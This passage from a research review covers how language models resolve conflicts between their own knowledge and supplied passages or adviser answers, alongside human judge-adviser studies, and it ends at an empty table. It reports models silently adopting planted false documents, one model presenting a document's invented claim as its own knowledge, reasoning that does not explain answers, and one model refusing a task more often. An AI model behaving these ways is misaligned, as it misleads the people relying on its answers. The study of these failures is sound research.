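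Only GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 gave up correct answers for the passage's wrong ones over 60% of the time, although Wu and colleagues' summary attributes that rate to models in general. All six models accepted most of the right answers they needed, but they differed far more in how well they resisted wrong ones. Claude Opus and GPT-4o accepted right answers at almost the same rate, but GPT-4o adopted wrong ones about twice as often. GPT-4o led a popular public ranking at the time, so a strong general model was not necessarily good at rejecting errors in what it read.

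These rates apply to a collection in which Wu and colleagues had deliberately corrupted most of the passages. They do not measure how often a model goes wrong in ordinary use, where most passages may be accurate and deferring to them would cause fewer errors.

### Plausible errors get through

The further a corrupted value was from the model's own answer, the less often the model adopted it. In one example, GPT-4o first gave 20 mg as the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic, for agitation, while the reference answer was 30 mg. GPT-4o accepted a passage with the correct 30 mg and one with 45 mg, but kept its answer of 20 mg when the passage gave 3, 12 or 300 mg. Longpre and colleagues had found something similar with T5. When they replaced a date or number with a name, T5 chose the original answer over the inserted one at least 83% of the time on familiar questions.

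This fits the earlier calculation for questions with many possible answers. A model that is unsure of 20 mg should give more probability to 30 or 45 mg than to 300 mg, so it takes less evidence to move it to a nearby value. But resistance to distant values offers little protection against believable errors such as 45 mg, which is 50% above the maximum dose. A parent that would reject "Blob Lawnface" may still accept Albert II, a real monkey that went into space.

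An absurd error in the context can even help a model find the right answer. GPT-4o first named Kharkiv as the birthplace of Ivan Rybovalov, who was born in Simferopol. It accepted a passage that gave Sevastopol, but when the passage gave "Simpsonsopolis", it answered "Simferopol", apparently because the invented name was similar enough to the right one for the model to recover it.

### Confidence helps, but too little

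Models also adopted a passage's answer less often when they had been more confident in their own. Wu and colleagues measured confidence as the probability a model assigned to the words of its first answer, which they could read for three of the six models. For each 10-percentage-point rise in this probability, adoption fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject.

Adoption falls as confidence rises, as it should, but only by 4.5 points for every 10, so even a rise from no confidence to full confidence would lower it by only 45 points. If all passages on a subject were equally reliable, an ideal parent would always defer below a certain level of confidence and never defer above it. Part of the difference may come from using a model's probabilities to measure its confidence, since they need not match how often it is right. If they are a poor guide to its accuracy, it should give them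 less weight.

Wu and colleagues compared a prompt that told GPT-4 to adhere strictly to the passage with one that told it to consider the passage and use reasonable judgement based on what it knew. With the looser prompt, GPT-4 adopted the passage's answer less often, and adoption fell more steeply as its confidence in its own answer rose. The designer of a tree can therefore make a parent rely more or less on returned answers by rewording its prompt.

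When Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4o and Claude Opus four additional related documents, the models adopted fewer wrong answers. But they also gave more answers that matched neither their memory nor the original passage, and their overall accuracy fell.

### When the passage is right

A false passage written for an experiment differs from what a good search tool or a competent child returns, so Kortukov and colleagues used only real documents and only questions the model had first answered wrongly. One model, for instance, answered that the inventor Nikola Tesla contracted malaria in 1873, and was then given a biographical passage with the correct answer, cholera.

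The test covered open models from 2023 on six sets of questions. Plain harmful overrides, in which a model reads the right answer but repeats its own wrong one, were rare. Llama 2 7B did this on 0.4% to 3.4% of questions, depending on the set, and Mixtral, a larger model, on 0.1% to 6.2%. Each moved to the right answer about 77% of the time on average, and in most of the remaining cases it replaced one wrong answer with another. But a model that accepted everything it read would also score well, so the test does not show how these models would treat a false document.

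Models rarely kept their wrong answers, but they were more likely to do so when the wrong answer also appeared somewhere in the document. Suppose a parent's own answer for the first animal in orbit is Albert II, and its child returns, "The United States launched the monkey Albert II in 1949, but the first animal in orbit was Laika." The child's report addresses a common mistake, but because it mentions Albert II, it may be less likely to correct the parent than the single word "Laika" would be.

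### What the task calls for

Most of these experiments ask a question and supply a passage, which suggests that the model should answer from the passage. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, varied the task and kept the conflict the same. They first identified a model's belief by checking that it gave the same answer to several wordings of a question. They then supplied a passage that agreed with the belief, contradicted it plausibly, or contradicted it implausibly. For example, if a model believed that a boulder thrown up by an asteroid impact had carved the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, the plausible contradiction attributed them to the pull of Mars's gravity and the implausible one to a dance party.

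The newest model they tested was the December 2025 version of GPT-5.2. When they told it to rely only on its own knowledge, it gave its own view 89.2% of the time when the passage agreed with that view, 71.8% when the passage contradicted it implausibly, and 33.7% when the contradiction was plausible. So a model more than a year newer than those in *ClashEval* still followed believable text, this time against instructions.

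GPT-5.2 also had trouble when instructed to answer only from the passage. It scored about 31 percentage points lower when the passage implausibly contradicted its memory than when the passage agreed with it, the largest such gap of the six models. It had no general preference for memory or text, and whichever one it was instructed to ignore still influenced its answers.

The 33.7% does not measure harmful adoption, because Sun and colleagues drew their questions from collections in which real sources support conflicting answers, and they scored the model against its own earlier view, which may have been wrong. The result shows that a prompt telling a parent to trust its own knowledge may have little effect when the child's answer is believable.

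Adding an explanation of why the passage contradicted the model's view made models follow the passage more, which helped when the task was to answer from the passage and hurt when it was to answer from memory. This complicates the advice that a child should send its working along with its answer, because the working gives a parent more to check but may also make a wrong answer more persuasive.

Parents that only check a child's work may have the opposite problem and rely on their own knowledge when they shouldn't. GPT-4o had to judge whether responses matched a reference answer, regardless of whether it thought they were true. In one case, the passage claimed that people could treat toothache at home with sandpaper and motor oil. The question was whether home treatment was possible, and the reference answer and the response were both "yes". GPT-4o marked the response wrong because the advice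 was dangerous. A parent checking whether a child reported a source faithfully could likewise reject an accurate report because the parent disagrees with the source.

### How a statement is worded

Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, put 3,462 false statements, such as "the capital of France is London", into 19 kinds of wording each. They analysed 16 open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, with 1 to 30 billion parameters. For each model, they kept only facts that it knew. They counted a false statement as accepted only if the model then both affirmed it and denied the truth.

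Averaged over the models, the more persuasive wordings were commands ("Remember that London is the capital of France"), appeals to authority, formal language, emotional appeals and the tone people use with small children. Hedged statements, questions and reports of someone else's belief were less persuasive. Some of these results may reflect compliance with the prompt more than acceptance of the claim. "Suppose London is the capital of France" was also among the more effective wordings, and a model can answer under a supposition without accepting it as true.

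A parent that discounts hedged answers will behave roughly as it should if its children hedge when they are unsure. Otherwise, its decisions will depend on style. It would believe a confident child with poor judgement over a cautious child that is usually right, and a formal report format would make every child more persuasive, regardless of the child's accuracy.

Within the Llama and Gemma families, larger models generally accepted fewer false statements. Models with instruction training, which teaches them to respond to requests, usually accepted fewer than those without it, but there were exceptions, such as Qwen3 8B, whose instruction-trained version agreed with the false statements 18% more than the version without that training. Du and colleagues used only false statements, so they could not tell whether the more resistant models had better judgement or were less likely to accept any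 statement, true or false.

### Who is said to have made it

Whether a model accepts a claim can depend on the source the prompt names, even when nothing else changes. In *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested 27 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Llama 3 and Qwen3, on multiple-choice questions about common sense and school mathematics. The prompt attributed a right or wrong answer to the user, to a document, or to both. These assertions came with little or no evidence, so they resemble bare child answers more closely than the long passages used in other experiments do.

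They tested each model on both subjects, and documents had more influence than users in 39 of the 54 combinations. Post-training strengthened this preference. The Llama models gave users more weight than documents before post-training, but less afterwards. Qwen3 models also favoured documents more strongly when they reasoned before answering. This matters for a tree because its designer decides how to present a child's answer. The same sentence might carry more weight under the heading "retrieved document" than as a remark from the user, even though the child is equally reliable either way.

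Most models were poor at telling right assertions from wrong ones. In the averages Li and colleagues report by subject and source, models adopted 78% to 90% of the right answers they had missed, but kept only 31% to 41% of their own right answers against a wrong assertion. The most favourable combination of these averages gives a discrimination of only 31 percentage points. That is close to Claude Sonnet's result in *ClashEval*, although the models here were given hardly any evidence that could mislead them.

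### Text written by a model

Child answers in an automated tree are written by language models, and models seem to favour model-written text. *ClashEval* and similar tests examine whether a model follows a passage or its own memory, whereas *Blinded by Generated Contexts* (2024) tested which of two passages it follows. Each question came with one passage retrieved from Wikipedia and one written by a model, similar in length and in random order. Only one of the two led to the right answer.

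Given both a model-written passage and a Wikipedia passage, GPT-4 answered 91% of one set of questions correctly when only the model-written passage was right. When only the Wikipedia passage was right, it answered 18% correctly, although it had answered all of those questions correctly with the Wikipedia passage alone. GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models showed the same bias toward the model-written passage, and none of the four models scored above about 22% when only Wikipedia was right. All four models date from 2023.

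The preference for model-written passages persisted on questions where the model-written passage, the Wikipedia passage and the model's own memory each gave a different answer, so agreement with memory does not explain it. On one such set, where Wikipedia was always right, GPT-3.5 gave the model-written passage's answer 68% of the time, Wikipedia's 13% and its own less than 1%. *Blinded by Generated Contexts* attributes part of the preference to how closely the passages matched the question. Model-written passages shared about twice as many words with the question as Wikipedia passages did, and the preference was stronger where this difference was larger. The preference also weakened when the experimenters cut the model-written passages into incomplete pieces that could begin or end mid-thought, much as retrieval systems cut articles.

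A child answer has both of these advantages, since the child writes it in reply to the parent's exact subquestion and usually finishes its answer. Suppose a child returns a summary with supporting snippets, as in the system of Cai and colleagues, and the summary misreports a snippet. A parent with this preference would tend to believe the summary, even with the correct evidence just below it. The problem could be worse in a tree that uses one model for every role, because most of the models also preferred their own writing to other models' writing.

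## Do language models notice the conflict, and does noticing help?

A model that adopts a false statement may have missed the contradiction with its own knowledge, or it may have noticed the contradiction and followed the text anyway. Most of the experiments above recorded only the final answer, so they cannot distinguish these cases. In a tree, a parent can warn the worker above it about a conflict only if it notices the conflict.

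Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side Is Not Enough*, looked for such warnings. They took questions in psychology, economics and health from MMLU-Pro, a collection of advanced multiple-choice questions. For each question, one language model chose the most plausible wrong option, and another wrote a document supporting it without being told whether it was right. One question describes a man with a stab wound to the chest, swollen neck veins and no audible heart sounds. The right next step is to drain the sac around the heart, but the document recommends draining the chest cavity and cites a surgical manual and a systematic review.

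The five models were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two open models, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Luo and colleagues kept only questions that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time without a document, so almost every switch to the document's answer was a harmful adoption. Each model read the document and the question, wrote a justification of two to four sentences, and then chose an option. A separate model judged whether the answering model had flagged, in its justification, a conflict between the document's main claim and its own knowledge.

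The models chose the document's wrong answer more than half the time on all three MMLU-Pro subjects, most often in psychology. They also did so more than half the time on ConflictQA, which Xie and colleagues built, though less often than on MMLU-Pro. On FaithEval, whose passages openly contradict school science, they chose the wrong answer in a minority of cases. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 kept their right answers most often, while Gemini 3.5 Flash behaved more like the open models. Each set had only 25 to 50 questions before filtering.

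The models flagged the conflict in only about a third of their justifications, although every prompt contained one. GPT-5.4 flagged it much more often than the other four models. The models flagged it least often with the psychology documents, which also misled them most.

### Silent and flagged adoption

Luo and colleagues distinguish silent adoption, in which the model follows the document without mentioning a conflict, from flagged adoption, in which it mentions the conflict but still chooses the document's answer. Silent adoption was the more common failure, and flagged adoption was most visible in Gemini and Qwen.

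Suppose a parent knows about Laika, but its child returns Albert II. If the parent silently adopts this answer, it sends a wrong "no" up the tree with no sign of trouble, and asking it for a longer report would not help. If it flags the conflict, it might write, "Albert II, although I recall that Laika was first." The worker above can then ask another child to check if the tree passes justifications upward, but if the tree passes only answers, the result is as misleading as silent adoption.

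Even a justification may omit the conflict. Gemini and the two open models flagged the conflict substantially more often in their reasoning, which users often do not see, than in the justification, while Claude did the opposite. Designers who want these warnings may therefore need to read some models' reasoning and other models' justifications.

Every model kept its own answer much more often when it flagged the conflict, but this does not show that noticing the conflict helped. A model that was already going to keep its answer had to explain why the document disagreed, and an implausible document could prompt both the flag and the right answer.

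Plausibility did matter in a second experiment, in which the models helped a user with a task based on the document, such as updating an emergency department's protocol. The five models first rated each document's plausibility. They flagged the conflict in nearly all responses for the documents rated least plausible, but in only about 25% for those rated most plausible, whose errors a reader was least likely to catch.

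Claude Sonnet 5 refused the task more often than the other models, whereas GPT-5.4 usually did the work but corrected the false claim more often. In a tree, a refusal would resemble the question mark that Christiano and colleagues' hand-written expert returns. Raising the stakes from personal notes to an official document hardly changed how often the models flagged the conflict, but with more formal documents they less often made clear which claims came from the document and which from their own knowledge. Luo and colleagues gave no system prompt, so the results do not show how much an instruction to report disagreements would help.

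### Noticing a conflict does not settle it

A parent can notice that its child disagrees whether it correctly remembers Laika or wrongly remembers Albert II. *Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham Van and Tran, 2026) shows that noticing the conflict should change the parent's decision only if the parent is more likely to notice it when one source is right than when the other is.

Pham Van and Tran tested this on AdaCAD, a method that measures how much a passage changes a model's predictions. The larger the change, the more AdaCAD pushes the model towards the passage. With Llama 3.1 8B, the measured change was slightly larger when the passage was wrong than when it was right. Among wrong passages, however, it averaged 0.375 when the model knew the answer and 0.367 when it did not, a difference within the noise. On 267 questions that the model could answer alone but that came with a wrong passage, it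 answered wrongly 20% of the time without AdaCAD and 70% with it. When the passage was right, AdaCAD gave the best results of any method tested.

A written flag could be more informative than this measure, because a model can give reasons for its doubt. Luo and colleagues counted far fewer flags when the documents were correct. But the models already knew the answers to those questions, so the correct documents agreed with them. The experiment does not show how often a model would flag and then reject a correct answer that it had not reached itself. If a parent did this, its flags would lead to harmful overrides.

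Models may also hold information about a conflict that their answers don't reflect. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied passages that contradict each other, as the answers from two children might. It trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to tell conflicting inputs from consistent ones. For most types of conflict, the probes on Llama 3.1 8B scored above 0.85, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yet the model answered only 27.5% of questions correctly when some passages contained misinformation.

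A successful probe shows that a classifier can extract the information, but the model may not use it. An intervention gives stronger evidence about what affects the answer. Yang and colleagues found that the model's internal state was biased towards whichever passage came first. When they shifted it towards the average of the states that the passages produced separately, accuracy on conflicts about dates and times rose from 19.5% to 38.7%. This bias had therefore probably caused some of the errors.

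### Attention heads

Other researchers have looked for the parts of a model that favour memory or context. Much of this research concerns attention heads, small components that select earlier words in the text and carry information from them to the position where the model is predicting the next word. GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, has 1,200 of them.

*Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (2023) identified memory heads, which promote the memorised answer, and in-context heads, which promote the answer in the text. Turning down a single memory head switched more than 80% of the model's predictions to the answer in the text. Switching predictions to the memorised answer was harder. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) applied the same labels to the most influential 5% of heads for each source, and traced the conflict to the point where contradictory information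 from the two groups comes together.

Later research suggests that this division is less stable. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025) compared the effect of a single false sentence, such as one giving the wrong capital of a country, with that of a coherent false paragraph. In Gemma 2B, a small open model, removing any of four heads made the model more likely to repeat the false sentence. When the prompt contained the paragraph instead, removing two of those heads made the model less likely to repeat the false answer. The same head can therefore support memory in one prompt and context in another. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) concludes from this result that adjusting one head may not reliably steer a model.

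Interventions that work separately can also interfere with each other. In the false-paragraph test, Gemma gave the correct memorised answer a probability of 0.03. Removing the head with the largest individual effect raised this to 0.12, and removing the top three raised it to 0.24, but removing the top ten raised it only to 0.14. Changing an early head alters the input to later heads, which may change their roles.

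Li, Chen and Tong dealt with this by running the model twice. They recorded the outputs of a few selected attention heads in the first run, then added scaled copies of them in the second. When Gemma was given false paragraphs, this raised its average accuracy from 0.2% to 73.4%, while telling it to answer from memory reached only 10.5%. On tests where the context supplied the desired answer, a version that increased reliance on context raised average accuracy from 45.0% to 66.2%.

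These effects are large, but the researchers chose in advance which source to promote. The method changes how much a model defers but does not help it judge when to defer. Li, Chen and Tong also analysed a simplified two-layer model that learns both to recall facts and to copy words from its context. Training can give one attention head both jobs. When the two conflict, the stronger learned association determines the output, and no part of the model assesses which source is more reliable.

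Researchers can also increase a model's attention to the text. *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) multiplied selected heads' strongest attention value on the context by ten before the model normalised these values, which steered the model from its memorised answer to the one in the context. Observing where a head attends is weaker evidence than changing its attention. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that attention does not guarantee that information flows from the attended words to the answer, and that removing a head measures its effect better.

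Heads are only part of the mechanism. According to *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, can overwrite information from the context with trained knowledge. The six models in Li, Chen and Tong's study also lacked instruction training, which workers in a tree usually have. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) notes that instruction training mostly changes lower and middle layers, whereas the influential heads are in later ones, so it is unclear how much the training changes what those heads do.

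### What the written reasoning shows

A model's written reasoning is easier to inspect than its attention heads, but it may not describe how the model reached its answer. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, tested eight model set-ups on 200 questions about famous and obscure subjects, each with a document that gave a wrong answer. In one prompt, a user reported finding a source that contradicted the model's earlier answer. In another, the model was told to use its own knowledge because the document might contain errors.

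In 71 cases, all about obscure subjects, the same model followed the document under one prompt and rejected it under the other. Jeripity Venkata removed phrases such as "the document says" and measured how similar the two pieces of reasoning were. The average similarity was 0.784, compared with 0.817 when the model gave the same answer twice and 0.140 for unrelated questions. In one pair, Claude Sonnet 4.6 described Tsutomu Seki both times as an astronomer who had discovered a comet and taught guitar. It then partly accepted a document's claim that he was a politician in one response and rejected it in the other.

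This suggests that much of the reasoning displays knowledge rather than explaining the decision. But two texts about the same person will be similar whatever they conclude, and the decisive difference can be a single sentence, like the one in the Seki example that raised the possibility of another man with the same name. The high similarity therefore does not show that the reasoning had no effect. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning clearly changed with its answer, and it supplied only 12 of the pairs.

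The models' stated confidence was slightly more informative. For obscure subjects, models with lower confidence were more likely to follow the document, and confidence was higher when the model had known the fact beforehand. The second relationship accounted for only about 2% of the variation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often followed documents confidently even when prompted to rely on its own knowledge.

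Some responses also presented the document's claim as something the model already knew. When asked about The Hague and given a document that placed it in Douglas County, Llama 4 Maverick claimed to have found a village of that name in Nebraska, but no such village exists. Jeripity Venkata estimates that about 9% of Llama's responses that followed a document contained such claims. In a tree, this would make one mistake look like two pieces of evidence. If a parent wrote "the child reports Albert II, and I also know this to be true", a worker reading it would have good reason to raise its confidence, although the parent had only repeated the child.

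### A wrong last line under correct working

Changing a piece of reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes is a more direct test of whether a model uses it. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, gave open models correct working for school mathematics problems but replaced the last line with a wrong answer. The models could rarely solve these problems without the working, so the test measures how they read it, not whether they keep to their own knowledge when the text contradicts it.

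| Model | Gave the wrong answer in the last line | Gave the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 63% | 28% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 98% | 2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 73% | 27% |
| Qwen3 14B | 48% | 52% |
| Phi-4 14B | 30% | 39% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 1% | 94% |

The largest model almost always recovered the right answer. The other differences depend partly on the prompt's format. With the format Garcia used for Phi-4 and the 32B model, Qwen 2.5 7B followed the wrong line 59% of the time instead of 100%.

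Garcia also combined right and wrong working with right and wrong last lines. Qwen3 8B scored 98.7% with wrong working and a right last line, but only 35.3% with right working and a wrong last line. When Garcia moved the wrong answer to a header above the question, Qwen 2.5 7B followed it only 2% of the time. A child's working may provide little protection for a small parent model, because the parent may copy the conclusion without checking the steps.

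Only the last line changed, so that line caused the wrong answers, but the experiment does not show why. The models may have treated the line as an instruction, completed a familiar format, or given extra weight to recent text. The experiment also does not show that reasoning steps are useless when a model writes its own. Of the problems Qwen 2.5 3B went on to solve, it could already answer fewer than 4% correctly when Garcia interrupted it after its first step.

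A model can favor its own earlier conclusion just as strongly. Li, Shi and Li (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, had models reason from altered passages, then replaced the passages with the originals. When three models continued from their stored reasoning, they followed the new evidence in only 10% to 24% of cases. When they received the same reasoning as text in a separate request, followed by the evidence, they did so in 41% to 78%. For two of the models, most of this difference was due to whether the reasoning or the evidence came last.

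Telling a model to look for a conflict did not help. Qwen3 14B followed the new evidence 14.1% of the time when it continued its reasoning, and 12.9% when the prompt told it to check its reasoning against the evidence and follow the evidence if they disagreed. It followed the evidence 86.6% of the time when it reasoned again from the new evidence, with the old reasoning presented as notes that might be wrong, but it generated about twice as much text. If a child sends a corrected answer after its parent has drafted a conclusion, the parent should probably restart its reasoning instead of only checking the draft.

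## How do people and language models weigh an adviser's answer against one they have already given?

A parent that has already written an answer may treat a child's reply differently from a parent that reads the reply first. In most of the experiments above, researchers recorded a model's own answer in a separate run, so the model never had to revise an answer already in its context. Psychologists have for decades asked people to answer a question before showing them advice, and several recent experiments do the same with language models.

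### The judge–adviser experiment

In a judge–adviser experiment, a person called the judge estimates a quantity, sees an adviser's estimate, and then gives a final estimate. The judge corresponds to a parent and the adviser to a child. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, asked 30 students for the dates of 15 historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. The students then saw each question again, along with their own first estimate and one from another student, and could revise their answer. They saw no reasons for the other estimate and earned a bonus for accuracy.

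Yaniv measured the influence of the advice as the fraction of the distance that a judge moved towards it:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a student first guesses 1905 for the Suez Canal, and the adviser estimates 1830, which is 75 years earlier. If the student's final answer is 1885, the student has moved 20 of those 75 years, so the weight of advice is 20/75, or 0.27. The weight would be 0 if the student ignored the advice and 1 if the student adopted it.

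The average weight given to advice in Yaniv's experiment was also 0.27. The advisers were about as accurate as the judges, so a weight near 0.5 would have been reasonable. Psychologists call this tendency to favour one's own estimate over equally good advice egocentric discounting.

The students discounted advice selectively. The more knowledgeable half gave it a weight of 0.20 and the less knowledgeable half 0.33. In another experiment, Yaniv created the advice by adding years to the judge's own estimate or subtracting them, so that half of the advice was in the direction of the correct answer and half was in the opposite direction. Judges gave more weight to advice in the correct direction, although they could rely only on memory.

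Discounting a single adviser's answer also made their estimates only slightly less accurate. Their average error fell from 56 years to 45 after they saw the advice. Yaniv calculated that raising every weight by 0.17, to about the best average level, would have reduced the error by only another 3% to 6%, which is within the noise.

### How far people move

Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, combined 346 results from 129 sets of data, covering 17,296 people. On average, people moved 39% of the way towards the advice. The figure depended on how the experimenters had described the adviser:

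- 32% for advisers who sounded worse than the judge, such as novices;
- 37% for advisers described neutrally, usually as other participants;
- 48% for advisers who sounded better, such as experts, or for the average of many people's estimates.

If both estimates are right on average and their errors are independent, then under the inverse-variance rule for numerical answers, the 48% weight is right for an adviser about as accurate as the judge, and the 32% weight is right for one whose typical error is about one and a half times as large. An adviser with half the judge's typical error should get 80%. So people responded to the descriptions in the right direction, but they treated an apparent expert roughly as an equal. A parent that did the same would give too little weight to answers from its best children and, if some children were very poor, too much to answers from its worst.

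The difference between 32% and 37% is small. Bailey and colleagues discuss the results as if there were no difference, although they found one in their main statistical model. They suggest that people fear an average adviser's bad advice more than they value the good advice, and so treat the average adviser much like a poor one.

The real figures may be somewhat lower. Correcting for studies that may be unpublished reduces the three averages to 29%, 36% and 41%, though a second test found no clear sign of missing studies in any of the three groups. Researchers also usually score a judge who moves away from the advice as 0 instead of giving a negative weight, which raises the average.

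When the adviser was described neutrally, people moved 35% of the way toward the advice on questions with a definite answer, such as the number of coins in a jar, and 55% on uncertain or subjective ones, such as forecasts and ratings. Bailey and colleagues found no effect of age, gender or national culture, but few of the studies included children or people over 65.

### Averaging or choosing

Many people do not compromise, although an average weight of 0.39 suggests that they usually do. In 2009 the psychologists Jack Soll and Richard Larrick pointed out that weights of advice typically form three clusters: one at 0 (people keep their own estimate), one at 1 (they adopt the adviser's), and one in between. Yaniv's results also show a wide spread. The weight was 0.3 or less on 58% of individual questions, 0.7 or more on 22%, and close to an even split on only 20%.

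Choosing one estimate gives up the chance for opposite errors to cancel. The Suez Canal opened in 1869, so the estimate of 1905 was 36 years too late and the adviser's estimate of 1830 was 39 years too early, but their average is wrong by only a year and a half. If the adviser had answered 1885, both estimates would have been too late, and their average of 1895 would have been wrong by 26 years, midway between the two errors. Averaging is therefore never worse than picking one of the two at random, and it is better whenever the estimates fall on opposite sides of the truth. *Intuitions About Combining Opinions* found that people commonly misjudge this benefit, though less often when they can see that the estimates fall on opposite sides.

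Choosing one estimate can still be better if one person is much more accurate and the judge can tell which. Soll and Larrick's model of the choice has three inputs: the difference in ability, the chance that the judge detects it, and how much information the two estimates share. The first two resemble the parent's problem of estimating p and r, and the third is the problem of children that make the same mistakes.

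People average more readily when neither estimate is their own. In *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved*, participants often ignored advice when revising their own estimate but averaged when combining two other people's estimates, even though the feedback about past accuracy was identical.

Having an opinion of their own can make people use others' estimates less accurately. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012), in *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, asked students how many calories various foods contain. One group estimated the calories in a food, then saw five other people's estimates and gave a final answer. A second group saw six estimates and a code letter instead of the food's name, so they could not form their own opinion. The second group's final answers were wrong by 66 calories on average, compared with 76 for the first group.

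The first group kept their own estimate unchanged 52.5% of the time. Averaging the six estimates would have cut their error to 55 calories. Even averaging two randomly chosen estimates would have given an error of 74 calories, slightly better than their final answers. Discounting loses more accuracy here than it did with Yaniv's single adviser because each additional estimate adds information that the judge discards. A parent with many children could lose accuracy in the same way.

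In a second experiment, Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel did not ask the first group for an initial estimate. Just knowing the food's name had the same effect, with errors of 76 calories against 66 for those who could not see it. Removing a parent's draft may therefore not be enough to remove its opinion's influence, at least if the parent is a person. Those who could not see the name were also less confident, though more accurate.

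### Why people favour their own answers

Yaniv argues that judges discount advice because they know the reasons for their own estimate but not for the adviser's. If so, discounting is a fairly sensible response to a lack of information, and a parent that receives a child's answer without the reasoning behind it is in the same position. This would also explain why more knowledgeable people discount advice more, since they can recall more evidence for their own view.

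Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2018) tested this explanation in *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* by secretly mislabelling answers. In their first experiment, 99 people estimated life expectancy in eight countries, then saw each estimate beside another participant's and could revise it. On one question, however, the number labelled as their own was arbitrary, and the number labelled as someone else's was their real estimate. Afterwards, 23% said they had noticed.

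If the others had relied on the reasons behind their original estimates, they should have favoured the "advice". Instead, in this experiment and three more, they favoured the number they thought was theirs. They might have invented new reasons for it on the spot. Trouche and colleagues tried to test this by putting people under time pressure, which should make such reasons harder to find, and the preference did not shrink. This is evidence against invented reasons, but it is only one negative result, and people may be able to invent reasons quickly even under time pressure.

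*Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved* concluded that neither access to reasons nor overrating oneself adequately accounts for people's preference for their own estimates. According to Trouche and colleagues, the judges in that paper's experiment did overrate their ability relative to their advisers', but they still gave their own estimates too much weight after the researchers had corrected for this.

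Trouche and colleagues propose that people discount advice as a default form of caution. Other people's interests rarely match one's own exactly, so it makes sense to be wary of what they say unless they offer good arguments or there is evidence that they are competent and honest. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* similarly argues that people in these experiments would earn more by taking more advice, but that they bring habits from a world in which too much trust can be very harmful. Watson and Morgan offer some direct support in *Can epistemic vigilance explain the underuse of social information?* When they gave players in a two-person game a reason to compete, advice became less honest and less influential.

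If human workers in a tree underweighted returned answers because they couldn't see the reasons behind them, sending the child's working would help. If they do so because they are cautious about the child's motives, it might help more to make clear that the workers share a goal. The swapped answers suggest that the label "yours" itself affects how much weight people give an answer, and a similar effect appears in language models.

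### A model's first answer, shown or hidden

Kumaran and colleagues could remove a model's memory of its first answer, which is impossible with people. In their main experiments, they asked Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, to choose between two latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 or 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. The wrong option was always 50% above or below the right one, and Gemma chose correctly about three quarters of the time.

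Kumaran and colleagues then asked Gemma each question again, this time with advice from a fictional language model. The prompt described this adviser as trained on the same data and gave its accuracy on these questions, which ranged from 50% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. The adviser's answer agreed with Gemma's first answer, opposed it, or was replaced by "xx". Gemma's first answer was either visible in the conversation or replaced by "xx". The researchers tested 2,000 questions under all 36 combinations of these settings. They measured Gemma's confidence by its output probabilities, rescaled to roughly match how often it was right.

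When the advice opposed its first answer, Gemma changed its answer in 39.2% of cases if the first answer was visible and in 85.0% if it was hidden. The question, the adviser and the advice were the same in both conditions.

Under the rule for one disagreement, Gemma should change its answer when the adviser's stated accuracy is higher than its own confidence. If its average confidence was about 0.75, in line with its accuracy, it should have switched for roughly half of the combinations of question and adviser. By this rough measure, it switched far too often when its first answer was hidden and somewhat too rarely when that answer was visible.

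Gemma used both numbers in the rule, switching more often when the adviser's stated accuracy was higher and less often when its own initial confidence was higher. But when its answer was hidden, it switched too readily. The confidence level below which Gemma switched more than half the time was 0.77 for an adviser with 50% accuracy (chance on a two-option question), 0.92 for one with 60% and 0.96 for one with 70%. These thresholds should have been 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7.

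### How one model can be both stubborn and too deferential

Two separate errors produce these results. One is that Gemma changes its confidence too much when advice opposes its first answer, whether or not it can see that answer. With the answer hidden, the change was on average 2.58 times as large as it should be under Bayes' rule. When advice agreed with Gemma, the change was almost exactly right (1.1 times as large), so Gemma does not overreact to all advice.

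The other error is that seeing its own answer makes Gemma more confident in it, which Kumaran and colleagues call a choice-supportive bias. When the adviser's answer was hidden, so that the prompt gave no new information, seeing its own answer raised Gemma's confidence by about 0.21. Gemma never changed its answer in that condition.

Suppose Gemma has a confidence of 0.8 in its first answer and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees. Gemma should keep its answer and lower its confidence by 0.17, to 0.63. When its first answer is hidden, its confidence falls 2.58 times as much, to 0.37, so it switches. When the answer is visible, seeing it raises Gemma's confidence by 0.21. Kumaran and colleagues found that, after allowing for this gain, the advice has about twice its proper effect, so Gemma's confidence ends at about 0.67, close to where it should be. This example applies average effects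 to a single case, but the full results are similar. After opposing advice, Gemma ended 0.30 underconfident on average when its answer was hidden and only 0.09 overconfident when it was visible.

So the stubbornness partly offsets the excessive deference. This is more coincidence than good judgement, because the two errors can differ in size, as they do in other models.

| Model | Changed its answer, first answer visible | Changed its answer, first answer hidden | Change in confidence relative to Bayes' rule, first answer hidden |
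|---|---|---|---|
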